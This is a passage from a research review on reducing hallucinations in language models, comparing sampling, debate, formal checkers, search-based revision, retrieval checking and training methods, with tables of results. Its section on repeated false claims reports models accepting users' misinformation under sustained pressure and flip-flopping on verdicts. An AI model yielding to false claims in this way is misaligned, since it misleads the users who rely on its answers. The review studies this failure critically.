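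Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. They do not claim to detect errors that a model has learned from its training data. Sampling may take less computation in future, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical estimator that achieves the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

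### Asking about invented references

Book and article titles are a convenient test of hallucination because a web search can usually settle whether they exist. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. Exact-title searches found no match for 47% of GPT-4's titles and 60% of ChatGPT's.

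Agrawal and colleagues then questioned each model about the titles it had generated. They asked directly, ten times, whether the reference existed, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. They also asked indirectly, in three separate conversations, who the authors were, and then had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw.

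For GPT-4, the two approaches worked about equally well. A randomly chosen real title outscored a randomly chosen invented one 88% of the time with the indirect question and 89% with the best direct one. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question was more accurate than any of the direct ones. Averaging the two approaches' scores gave the best results for every model, but neither approach worked well for GPT-3 and the smaller Llama models.

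The indirect question can fail to catch an invented title that resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times, because they wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". The method can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors. It can only remove references from the list, not replace invented ones with real ones. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "impractically expensive" and note that consulting a publication index would be more accurate.

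### Putting earlier answers back into the prompt

A model can give different answers to the same question even when it knows the answer. If a user asks for the name of a founder of Google, a model that alternates between Larry Page and Sergey Brin is right every time, but its semantic entropy is as high as that of a model guessing between two birth years. In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to tell these cases apart in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. They put an earlier answer into the next prompt as a possible answer, ask the question again, and measure how much the probabilities of the model's answers change.

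Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model first answers $a$, and $p(b \mid a)$ the probability that it answers $b$ when the prompt contains $a$. Averaging over the first answers gives $\bar p(b) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(b \mid a)$. For two rounds, the measure is the mutual information between the answers:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a)\,p(b \mid a)\,\log\frac{p(b \mid a)}{\bar p(b)}.$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. If it has learned that both are right, adding one of them to the prompt should leave the probabilities at 50% each, so $I = 0$. If it hasn't learned which answers are right, adding one might raise that answer's probability to 90%, which gives $I = 0.37$. The entropy of the first answers is 0.69 in both cases.

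In their experiments, the measure performed about as well as semantic entropy on questions with one right answer, and better when the test also included questions with many right answers. Here iterative prompting tests whether the model knows the answer, rather than correcting it. The test relies on the same susceptibility to suggestion that makes asking "Are you sure?" harmful, and a wrong answer would still pass if the model kept giving it despite the suggestions.

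Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tried a cruder way of unsettling answers, by adding the model's draft answer and an unrelated question with its answer to the prompt before asking again. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, precision on trivia questions rose from 78% to nearly 100%, but the model no longer gave 22% of the answers it had got right before. The results for a smaller Gemma model were worse on both measures, but they are identical to those published for a differently trained version of that model, so one set may be a copying error.

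### Debate between copies of a model

In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, and each then receives the others' answers and updates its own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, usually ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds. On biographies of 524 computer scientists, debate raised the factual score from 66.0% to 73.8%, while asking one copy to reflect on its answer raised it to 68.3%. On 100 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, while reflection lowered it to 57.7%.

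The exam result is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of nearly five points. In the biography test, ChatGPT judged whether each biography was consistent with a list of facts from Wikipedia. The score ignored facts on which ChatGPT was uncertain, as well as false claims about matters outside the list, so a biography could score better by leaving out a doubtful detail. Du and colleagues report that copies often dropped facts on which they disagreed, so some of the gain may come from leaving facts out.

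They also observed that copies quickly changed their answers on facts about which the model was uncertain, but that it was hard to get them to change an answer they had all started with. They suggest measuring confidence by how easily the copies change their answers, much as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues later did. Agreement at the end of a debate is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, since in some debates every copy ended up confidently giving the same wrong answer.

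Du and colleagues did not test debate against voting on these factual tasks because, they said, the answers were hard to compare. This is true of biographies, but they could easily have taken a vote on the multiple-choice questions. Without that test, the gain from debate could come from having three copies of the model answer instead of one.

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for mathematics. They used the same prompts and model version as Du and colleagues, but tested all 1,319 GSM8K problems instead of 100. Three copies produce three answers at the start and three more in each round:

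| Answers generated per problem | Debate | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Two rounds of debate between copies of a model used nine answers and were 5.2 points less accurate than a vote among nine answers. The debate did score slightly higher than a vote among three answers, but more samples improve a vote even if no copy sees another's work, so an unequal comparison makes a gain from sampling look like a gain from discussion. Even matching the number of answers favours debate, because it ignores the processing needed for the copies to read one another's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate raised a small reasoning model's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one test, but took 14.6 times as much text processing as a single answer.

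*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons of debate and voting at equal budgets, and reports that debate did better at some budgets and voting at others. In Qian's own experiment, whose models included GPT-5.6, a model copy's last answer in a debate matched its first in more than 90% of comparisons. The experiment used opinion questions, so it is weak evidence about accuracy, but debate can't correct errors if the participants rarely change their answers.

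### How many right answers abstention costs

If the samples disagree and none is clearly right, the safest response is to abstain. Altinisik and colleagues measured the downside of this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as a comparison for their training method VeriFY. The table gives percentages of all questions before and after the models abstained when samples disagreed. The last column is calculated from the net changes.

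| Model | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.0 | 22.0 → 11.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 → 72.8 | 23.1 → 13.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 54.9 | 32.2 → 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 → 14.8 | 40.5 → 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 58.4 | 14.8 → 2.1 | 1.7 |

Abstaining halved Gemma-2-9B's errors and lost few right answers. It eliminated 86% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, but also more than a quarter of its right answers. For Llama, abstaining is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer matters more than giving 1.7 right ones, which may be true for drug doses but probably not for a trivia quiz.

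Some of the loss may come from errors in comparing answers rather than from real disagreement between them. Altinisik and colleagues found that smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge reliably whether answers were consistent, and suggested that a more capable model may have to make the comparison. That could explain why Qwen2.5-3B withheld more than 80% of its answers.

The results were also worse on harder questions. On HotpotQA, Gemma-2-9B lost about a fifth of its right answers, and 44% of the answers it still gave were wrong. On FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, it lost 9% of its right answers, and 45% of the remaining answers were wrong. Outdated knowledge is a likely reason for the many remaining errors on FreshQA, since a model can consistently repeat a fact that is no longer true.

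## Experiments in which something outside the model checks the answer

A search engine or a program can give a model information it lacks, which re-asking alone can't do. But when a loop combines a tool with repeated revision, the gain could come from either. In the clearest comparison, most of the gain on factual questions required the tool, while most of the gain on mathematics came from revising without it.

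### A faulty plan and a formal checker

In these loops, the model drafts an answer and a tool tests it. If the test finds a fault, a program adds a description of the fault to the next prompt, and the model revises its draft. The loop ends when a draft passes or after a set number of rounds. Like oracle labels, a perfect checker never sends a correct answer back for revision. Unlike oracle labels, a checker can be used on problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

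*Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) sketched such a loop for planning in autonomous systems, where a hallucinated step could be catastrophic. A few months later, *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) worked through an example with six numbered blocks. At the start, block 4 is on block 1, which is on block 6. Block 2 is on block 3, and block 5 stands alone. The goal is to have 1 on 2, 5 on 3 and 6 on 4. A plan can "unstack" a block from another or "pick up" a block from the table.

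| Step | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Unstack 4 from 1, put it down, unstack 1 from 6, put it down | The same |
| 5–6 | Pick up 2, stack it on 3 | Unstack 2 from 3, put it down |
| 7–8 | Pick up 1, stack it on 2 | Pick up 5, stack it on 3 |
| 9–10 | Pick up 5, stack it on 3 | Pick up 6, stack it on 4 |
| 11–12 | Pick up 6, stack it on 4 | Pick up 1, stack it on 2 |

The first plan breaks a rule at step 5, because block 2 is on block 3, not on the table. It would also fail at step 10, when block 2 is still on block 3. The checker was Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. It traced the fault to the first five steps, and the next prompt listed them with the message that any plan beginning this way is incorrect. The message gave neither the reason nor the right move. The model found the right move itself, and its second plan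 passed.

These experiments were very preliminary. The first paper is four pages long and is described in the follow-up as a work-in-progress report. In the follow-up, GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 random problems with three blocks, nine of 20 with six and two of 20 with ten. The experiments included no comparison in which the model tried again without the checker's message, so it is unclear how much the feedback helped. The checker is more clearly useful when the loop reaches its limit without a valid plan, because the user then knows that the model hasn't found one. A model working alone would probably have handed over a faulty plan.

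### Why the checker needs a written specification

Z3 could reject step 5 only because someone had specified that a block must be on the table, with nothing on top of it, before it can be picked up. Jha and colleagues call an explicit formal specification crucial because it defines what counts as a correct output. Planning and programming problems often come with such rules, but checking a biography requires a record of the facts, because no set of rules implies a person's date of birth.

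The specification also has to be right. In the follow-up, a language model translated the English rules into logic. This spares users from learning a formal language, but a mistranslated rule could let a bad plan pass. The "provably correct" solutions that Jha and colleagues promise are correct only relative to that translation. People make mistakes in formal descriptions too. One example problem in Jha and colleagues' prompt describes a tower of six blocks and lists all six as clear, although only the top block has nothing on it.

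### Separating search from repetition

A search engine is the nearest thing to a formal checker for general knowledge. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model reason to an answer from memory, then asked it, "What's the problem with the above answer?" The model wrote a search query, and a program returned up to 400 characters from the top Google result. After one or more searches, the model wrote a critique and a new answer. This repeated for up to three rounds, stopping early if the answer stayed the same in two consecutive corrections.

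They tested this on 500 questions each from AmbigNQ (questions people typed into Google, with their ambiguities resolved), TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They also ran two versions that help separate the effects of search and repetition. One kept the revision prompts but removed the search engine, so the model had to write its own "search results". The other was ReAct, an existing method in which the model searches while working out its first answer and doesn't revise it afterwards. The table shows how much each version changed ChatGPT's F1 score compared with its first answer without search. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

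| Version | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without search | +3.0 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +2.3 |
| Search without revision | +0.5 | −9.4 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Search and revision | +10.6 | +2.5 | +10.1 | +7.7 |

With ChatGPT, repeated revision without search produced about 30% of the full loop's average gain. A vote among ten independent answers gained just as much, 2.5 points on average, so ChatGPT's critiques without search helped no more than extra samples did. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the full loop with search gained 5.6 points, and revision without search gained nothing.

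On average, search alone did not account for the rest. It provided about three quarters of the gain on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, but made answers much worse on TriviaQA. ChatGPT could already answer many of the TriviaQA questions without search, and short extracts from web pages may have made it change correct answers to wrong ones. The full loop starts with an answer from the model alone and then adds search results, which seems to be why it did better than either part by itself.

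ReAct isn't an ideal control for CRITIC, because the two use different searches and prompts. Gou and colleagues didn't run the cleanest test, which would give the model the question and the same extracts in a single prompt. They did apply CRITIC's loop to ReAct's answers, which raised ChatGPT's average score from 61.6 to 68.0. A second pass with search can therefore help even after a first, though it also brings in more evidence.

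Z3 decides whether an answer is wrong, but with a search engine the model has to judge that from the extract, and it can misjudge. In a second run, Gou and colleagues applied the loop only to answers that oracle labels marked as wrong. Comparing the two runs shows roughly how many wrong answers the ordinary loop corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. For every 100 questions on AmbigNQ, ChatGPT corrected about 18 answers and made about eight wrong. On TriviaQA it corrected eight and made six wrong, which is why accuracy there rose by only about two points. Some of these changes may be differences in wording, since the count requires an exact match with the reference answer.

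The critiques helped the model find better answers. With oracle labels, revising after a critique beat picking the best of several fresh attempts by 3.3 points for ChatGPT and 4.5 for text-davinci-003. Two or three rounds of critique and revision gave most of the benefit.

In mathematics, repeated revision produced most of the improvement even without an outside check. The models solved problems by writing short Python programs, and an interpreter returned error messages and results. Over three sets of problems, revision with the interpreter raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 7.0 points on average, and revision without it raised accuracy by 5.5. Most of both gains came from TabMWP, a set of word problems with tables, where accuracy rose by 14 points with the interpreter and 12 without it. The problem and the program are both in the prompt, so the model can find a mistake by rereading them, but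 rereading won't supply a missing fact such as a birthday.

More recent evidence on factual questions is consistent with this. In tests by Polat and colleagues, a database lookup removed far more of the wrong chemical formulas than Chain-of-Verification without tools did. The tests favoured the lookup because the database contained the exact answer.

### Making a text agree with its sources

When a text is longer, an editor can make it agree with its sources by deleting most of it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *RARR*. In their system, Google's PaLM model writes questions that cover each claim in a passage. A program searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant extract. PaLM then checks the extracts one at a time and edits the passage only if an extract contradicts it. In one example, a passage gave 2016 as the year an Indian pay commission submitted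 its report. An extract gave the date as 19 November 2015, and PaLM changed only the year.

The test used 150 passages of each type. Annotators judged what share of sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported, and whether the edited passage completely kept the original's intent. Gao and colleagues gave the same evidence to EFEC, an earlier editing model that another group had trained on single sentences.

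| Passages | Supported before editing | After RARR | After EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90% | 16% |
| PaLM's reasoning on yes/no questions | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 93% | 6% |
| Replies by LaMDA, a dialogue model | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 96% | 40% |

EFEC scored much higher than RARR on support, but it often cut a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept nearly all of each passage, so its smaller gains consist mainly of corrections. The scores before editing already count the evidence that the search found, so they measure what retrieval achieves without revision. Editing raised them by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of the sentences still lacked full support.

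A source can support a false claim, so a better test of accuracy is whether a reader could get the right answer from the edited passage. When PaLM extracted short answers from the edited passages, accuracy rose by about 5% on the factual questions. It fell by up to 2.6% on the yes/no questions, depending on the editing system.

RARR edits a passage after the model has finished it, when an early mistake may already have led to others. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead check the text while the model is still generating it. They use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words to pick out doubtful passages, check those passages and correct any errors they detect before the model continues. This should limit the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found, and it avoids checking every claim. However, a popular misconception that the model generates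 with high probability would never trigger a check, even if a search could easily refute it.

### Checking retrieved answers in 2026

Many current systems retrieve text before the model answers, an approach known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still misread or ignore that text. *PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the model first rewrites the retrieved text as a list of short premises relevant to the question. The model then drafts an answer from the premises and scores, from 0 to 1, how well they support the draft. If the score falls below a threshold, the model revises the draft.

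The experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and kept the retrieval system the same throughout, so any gain must come from how the model used the retrieved text. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 questions from each of two sets.

| Procedure | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text, one answer | 71.2 | 62.4 |
| Premises weighted by importance, no support score | 69.8 | 47.7 |
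| Support score, no premises | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Premises, support score and revision | 73.3 | 95.1 |

Much of the gain of nearly 33 points on SQuAD may come from the format of the answers rather than from checking. SQuAD's answers are short phrases copied from a passage. On 100 questions for which Huang, Yang and colleagues compared individual answers, PAVE corrected 23 of the 25 errors that the version without premises had made, and introduced one new error. The median answer also shrank from 71 words to two, the same as the median reference answer. Some of the longer answers may have contained the right phrase but lost credit for the extra words. The comparison doesn't include a prompt that simply asked for the shortest possible answer, which would have tested this.

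The biomedical questions in PubMedQA can only be answered yes, no or maybe, so length matters much less. The full procedure gained 2.1 points on this set, or 21 questions out of 1,000, which is small enough to be partly chance. The results also don't cleanly separate the effect of the premises from that of the revision. A version with premises but no support score or revision did worse than a plain answer on both sets, but it also weighted the premises by importance, which may have caused the loss.

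*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026; first presented at a conference in August 2025) describes CoVe-RAG+, a system that combines Chain-of-Verification with retrieval to answer engineering questions, such as whether a design complies with a standard. The system drafts an answer from retrieved documents, writes a checking question for each claim and answers it from the same documents. If its confidence in a claim is low, it retrieves more documents and tries again. It flags claims that it can't verify.

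The design is sensible, and the comparison looks like the right one for separating the effect of retrieval from that of checking. The reported FActScores are 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination. But Dhuliawala and colleagues published the same three scores in 2023 for versions of Llama 65B that wrote biographies without retrieval, using no checking, joint checking and factor-and-revise respectively. The headline improvement of 28% is also the same. Three different systems answering engineering questions are very unlikely to match those scores to the decimal place, and the paper doesn't explain the match, so the scores aren't usable evidence about CoVe-RAG+ until somebody does.

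The paper also reports that five mechanical engineers rated a sample of 100 answers. They gave the combined system an average of 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.8 for Chain-of-Verification without retrieval. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't show how much the checking added, because the engineers didn't rate a version with retrieval alone.

### When the evidence is wrong or missing

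A loop that revises answers to match retrieved evidence can replace a true statement with a false one. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a passage correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search returned an extract from a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and PaLM changed NBC to MeTV. The extract was accurate but irrelevant to where the series first aired.

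Checking for a contradiction before editing prevents some of these errors. When Gao and colleagues removed that step, an extract about ballast water as a common route for invasive species led PaLM to write that ballast water had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, though the extract didn't mention the starfish. On the factual passages, removing the step led to more editing and left the text less well supported by the evidence.

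The wording of the search also affects the results. One passage claimed that California produces the most peaches of any US state. Searching for that sentence found an article that agreed, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. Asking an open question avoids searching only for agreement, as it did in Chain-of-Verification, but it can't establish which article is right. PAVE has the same limit, since a high support score means only that an answer agrees with the retrieved text, which may be outdated or biased.

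When the search finds nothing useful, the loop has to keep the claim or delete it. RARR tends to keep claims it can't support, so an invented detail about an obscure subject can survive because nobody has written about it. Deleting every claim without a source would remove such details, but also many true statements. Gao and colleagues give the example of "Video games require electricity", a statement so obvious that their search found only articles on related topics.

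Correct evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five, a model answered that he needs only one because he has five fingers on each hand. RARR found evidence that he has four fingers on each hand and corrected the number, but didn't change the conclusion that one hand is enough.

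## Comparisons across models, from older chatbots to reasoning models

A model that checks its own answer can rely only on its own abilities, so the effect of a second prompt could change as models improve. Recent comparisons that give several models the same prompts show gains on many tasks, but the gains depend at least as much on the task as on the model, and the strongest models usually gain little. Some developers have begun training models to check an answer before they give it, which leaves less to gain from a second prompt.

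### Five models on the same exam

Stav and colleagues tested models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google without giving them search tools or correct answers. Their hardest test was 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Each model answered a question, wrote a critique of its answer, and answered again with the critique in the prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts of changed answers.

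| Model | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Revision repaired 31 of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 200 answers (15.5%) and spoiled 17 (8.5%), which raised its share of right answers from 16.5% to the 23.5% in the table. For DeepSeek V3.1, it repaired 30 and spoiled 17. Stav and colleagues report significant gains for both models, but the evidence is borderline, since an exact two-sided test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significant, and its percentages correspond to only two more right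 answers. Across all five models, revision repaired 118 answers and spoiled 78, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Every model was more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one, and four of the five spoiled more than half of their right answers. Accuracy still rose because the models started with so few right answers. By the gain-and-loss formula, a model with Flash Lite's spoiling and correction rates but a starting accuracy of 50% would have lost about 16 percentage points.

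Models can also improve their scores unusually easily on this exam by changing their answers. Its creators selected questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and the multiple-choice questions generally have five or more options, so random guessing would score up to 20%. Four of the five models started below 20%, where even arbitrary changes can raise accuracy.

By a rough calculation, chance could account for much of the repair. If each model had changed its wrong answers as often as its right ones and picked at random from the four other options, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have repaired 19% of its errors and Mistral Large 16%, more than they did. DeepSeek V3.1 would have repaired 16%, about what it achieved. Flash Lite would have repaired 13% but actually repaired 19%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have repaired 7% but actually repaired 16%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore seems to have chosen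 its changes best. Its accuracy rose the least, but it also had the most right answers at risk.

### Answers that a model can check

The same models behaved very differently on 234 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every listed condition holds. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 82.9%, as it corrected 58% of its wrong answers and replaced fewer than 1% of its right answers with wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had replaced most of its right answers with wrong ones on the exam, kept all its right answers here.

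In a logic puzzle, the model can check its answer against each condition, and there is good reason to keep the answer if all the conditions hold, but exam questions rarely allow such a check.

Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each task without outside information. The average gain from revision was higher for tasks rated easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. Arithmetic with dates and times gained 12.7 points, while questions about sport lost 2.5 and film recommendations lost 4.3. The sample for each task was small and language models produced the ratings, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. But a question about someone's birthday is more like the tasks at the bottom of the ranking, because the answer can't be checked from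 the question alone.

### Better checking or more thinking

Some of the gains may come from the revision prompt allowing the model to reason when the first prompt did not. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt required a one-letter answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. The prompts for short-answer tasks differed in the same way, and DeepSeek V3.1's score on those tasks rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. A first prompt that invited reasoning might have achieved much of this gain in one pass.

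The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the logic puzzles. The first prompt instructed the model to analyse the conditions and find a solution, while the second instructed it to check each condition in turn. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompts added no new information about the task, but a more detailed instruction can help even without new information.

The exam is a fairer test because its first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the revised answer still benefited from a critique and a second attempt. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the revised answer with a vote among several independent answers, a method that had beaten debate between copies of a model when both used the same number of answers. The exam results therefore show that more computation helped some models, but not that criticism was the best use of it.

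None of these tasks measures how revision affects a long factual text, as Stav and colleagues acknowledge. The exam also required an answer to every question, so a model couldn't improve its score by declining to guess. A test like the one of CoVe on Llama 65B, which counted the facts that remained in a biography, could rank the models quite differently.

### Do weaker models repair more of their errors?

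One explanation for the small gains of strong models is that their remaining errors are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports an "Accuracy-Correction Paradox", in which weaker models repair a larger share of their errors than stronger models do. The experiment used 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions. DeepSeek's chat model started at 94% accuracy and repaired five of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 started at 66% and repaired 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku started at 70% and repaired 29%.

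The evidence for a paradox is thin. DeepSeek's model fixed five errors and would have fixed eight at GPT-3.5's rate, so the finding rests on about three answers. The 95% confidence interval for the DeepSeek model's repair rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Yang and colleagues also found that the weaker model repaired a larger share of its errors on GSM8K (45% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 24% for GPT-4 Turbo), but GSM8K uses the same kind of question.

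The experiment also re-prompted the models only about answers already known to be wrong, so it couldn't measure how often re-prompting turns right answers wrong. The five corrections would have raised DeepSeek's overall accuracy by one percentage point, but if the same prompt had made six of its 470 right answers wrong, the model would have ended up less accurate than it started.

The results suggest that a model can correct an error without recognising it. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect when asked to judge them, yet it corrected 29% when asked to verify and fix them. GPT-3.5 called 82% incorrect but corrected only 27%. A likely reason is that a model asked for a correction works the problem again and sometimes succeeds. GPT-3.5's 82% is hard to interpret because the test contained only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything incorrect would have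 scored 100%.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku repaired fewer errors when each was given its own guess about where the error might be, but DeepSeek's model repaired eight instead of five. This conflicts with another of the paper's claims, that these hints hurt all three models.

Stav and colleagues' data allow a broader test of the paradox. The table shows the share of wrong first answers that each model corrected, with the accuracy of its first answers in brackets. The two reasoning columns come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

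| Model | Logic puzzles | Reasoning, short answers | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% (35%) | 15% (17%) | 12% (28%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% (76%) | 14% (29%) | 20% (35%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% (79%) | 22% (35%) | 11% (39%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% (61%) | 24% (38%) | 27% (42%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% (97%) | 9% (81%) | 25% (84%) |

On the logic puzzles, the more accurate models generally repaired a larger share of their errors, the reverse of the paradox. Gemini 3 Pro fixed all seven of its mistakes. On the short-answer tasks, Gemini 3 Pro repaired the smallest share, consistent with the paradox, but Flash Lite, the second most accurate model, repaired the largest. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mistral Large was the least accurate and repaired the smallest share. The paradox isn't a general rule, though it may hold for school mathematics, where weaker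 models make many calculation errors.

A strong model can gain little even if it is good at correcting errors. The two Gemini Pro models gained between one and three points on the logic puzzles, the reasoning tasks and the exam. Gemini 3 Pro's first answers to the puzzles were already almost all correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro still made plenty of errors on the exam, but its revisions corrected only slightly more answers than they made wrong.

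### When the user repeats a false claim

Repair rates are also hard to interpret in conversations where the user keeps making false statements. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026), a press release about a paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes tests of seven models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more susceptible to false statements about obscure topics, which fits the idea that a model is less likely to accept a false claim when its training data covered the subject well.

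A separate test used increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that had counted the letters in DEEPSEEK correctly, ranked as the most persuadable. The researchers attribute this mostly to its sarcastic replies, which they couldn't reliably interpret. Its ranking may therefore reflect its tone more than a willingness to accept falsehoods, so it is poor evidence that reasoning makes a model easier to persuade.

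Four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected every error when the researchers gave them a second opportunity. This result alone doesn't show that a second opportunity improves accuracy, because when the task is to accept or reject a statement, a model can correct every error just by reversing its verdict. The models would also have to keep their correct verdicts when given the same prompt.

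The researchers found that some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a failure they call "reverberation". With such a model, another prompt may produce the right verdict and the next may reverse it. Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, says the problem has remained unfixed over the three years of the study. But the newest of the seven models dates from early 2025, so the study can't show whether current models have the same weakness.

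A model that rejects a false claim in a separate prompt may still accept it in conversation. Stuff (2026) tests this directly. A model first generated true and false statements about a film or book, then tried to verify them in a separate interaction. The researchers then brought one of the false claims into a conversation, for example by saying how much they loved a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted claims they had earlier identified as false. Checking claims separately can keep a bad draft from influencing the verdict, but the user can reintroduce the error in the next message.

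Sustained pressure can reduce a model's accuracy far more than a single suggestion. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues tested how models respond to misleading and corrective arguments over several turns. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. These misleading arguments always favour a wrong answer, so a neutral re-prompt should do much less harm. But a user who keeps arguing against a right answer puts the model under the same kind of pressure.

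### Training models to check their answers

How a model treats an error also depends on where the error seems to come from. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models responded to mistakes in their own output and to mistakes that the prompt presented as someone else's. On two sets of mathematics problems, models used 180% and 74% more words that signal a correction when the mistakes were presented as someone else's. The models evidently had some ability to correct these errors but often failed to use it on their own work.

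This may be one reason why it helps to hide from a model that a draft is its own. Stav and colleagues' critique prompts called the model's own output a "proposed answer", and the biography prompts for Chain-of-Verification described the model's checks as coming "from another source". *Self-Correction Bench* links the failure to training, because models that had seen few examples of errors followed by corrections rarely signalled corrections of their own. Training on more such examples could therefore make it unnecessary to hide where the draft came from.

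Altinisik and colleagues developed VeriFY to train models to do this kind of checking on factual questions. For each training example, a model answers a question, and a larger model writes a second question to test that answer. The first model answers the test question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again with the test question and its answer in the prompt. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. The example ends with the answer if they do and with an abstention if they don't.

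These examples contain false answers, which the model could learn by accident. Altinisik and colleagues therefore used what they call masking, training the model to reproduce the checking and the final judgement but not the false answers. They also discarded examples in which the check gave the wrong signal, such as those where the second answer agreed with a false first answer.

The table shows TriviaQA results for the version that masks everything up to the last false answer. It gives right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, before and after training. The last two columns compare the cost of the trained check with the cost of abstaining when sampled answers disagree.

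| Model | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided | Same cost with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.7 | 22.0 → 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 → 70.9 | 23.1 → 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
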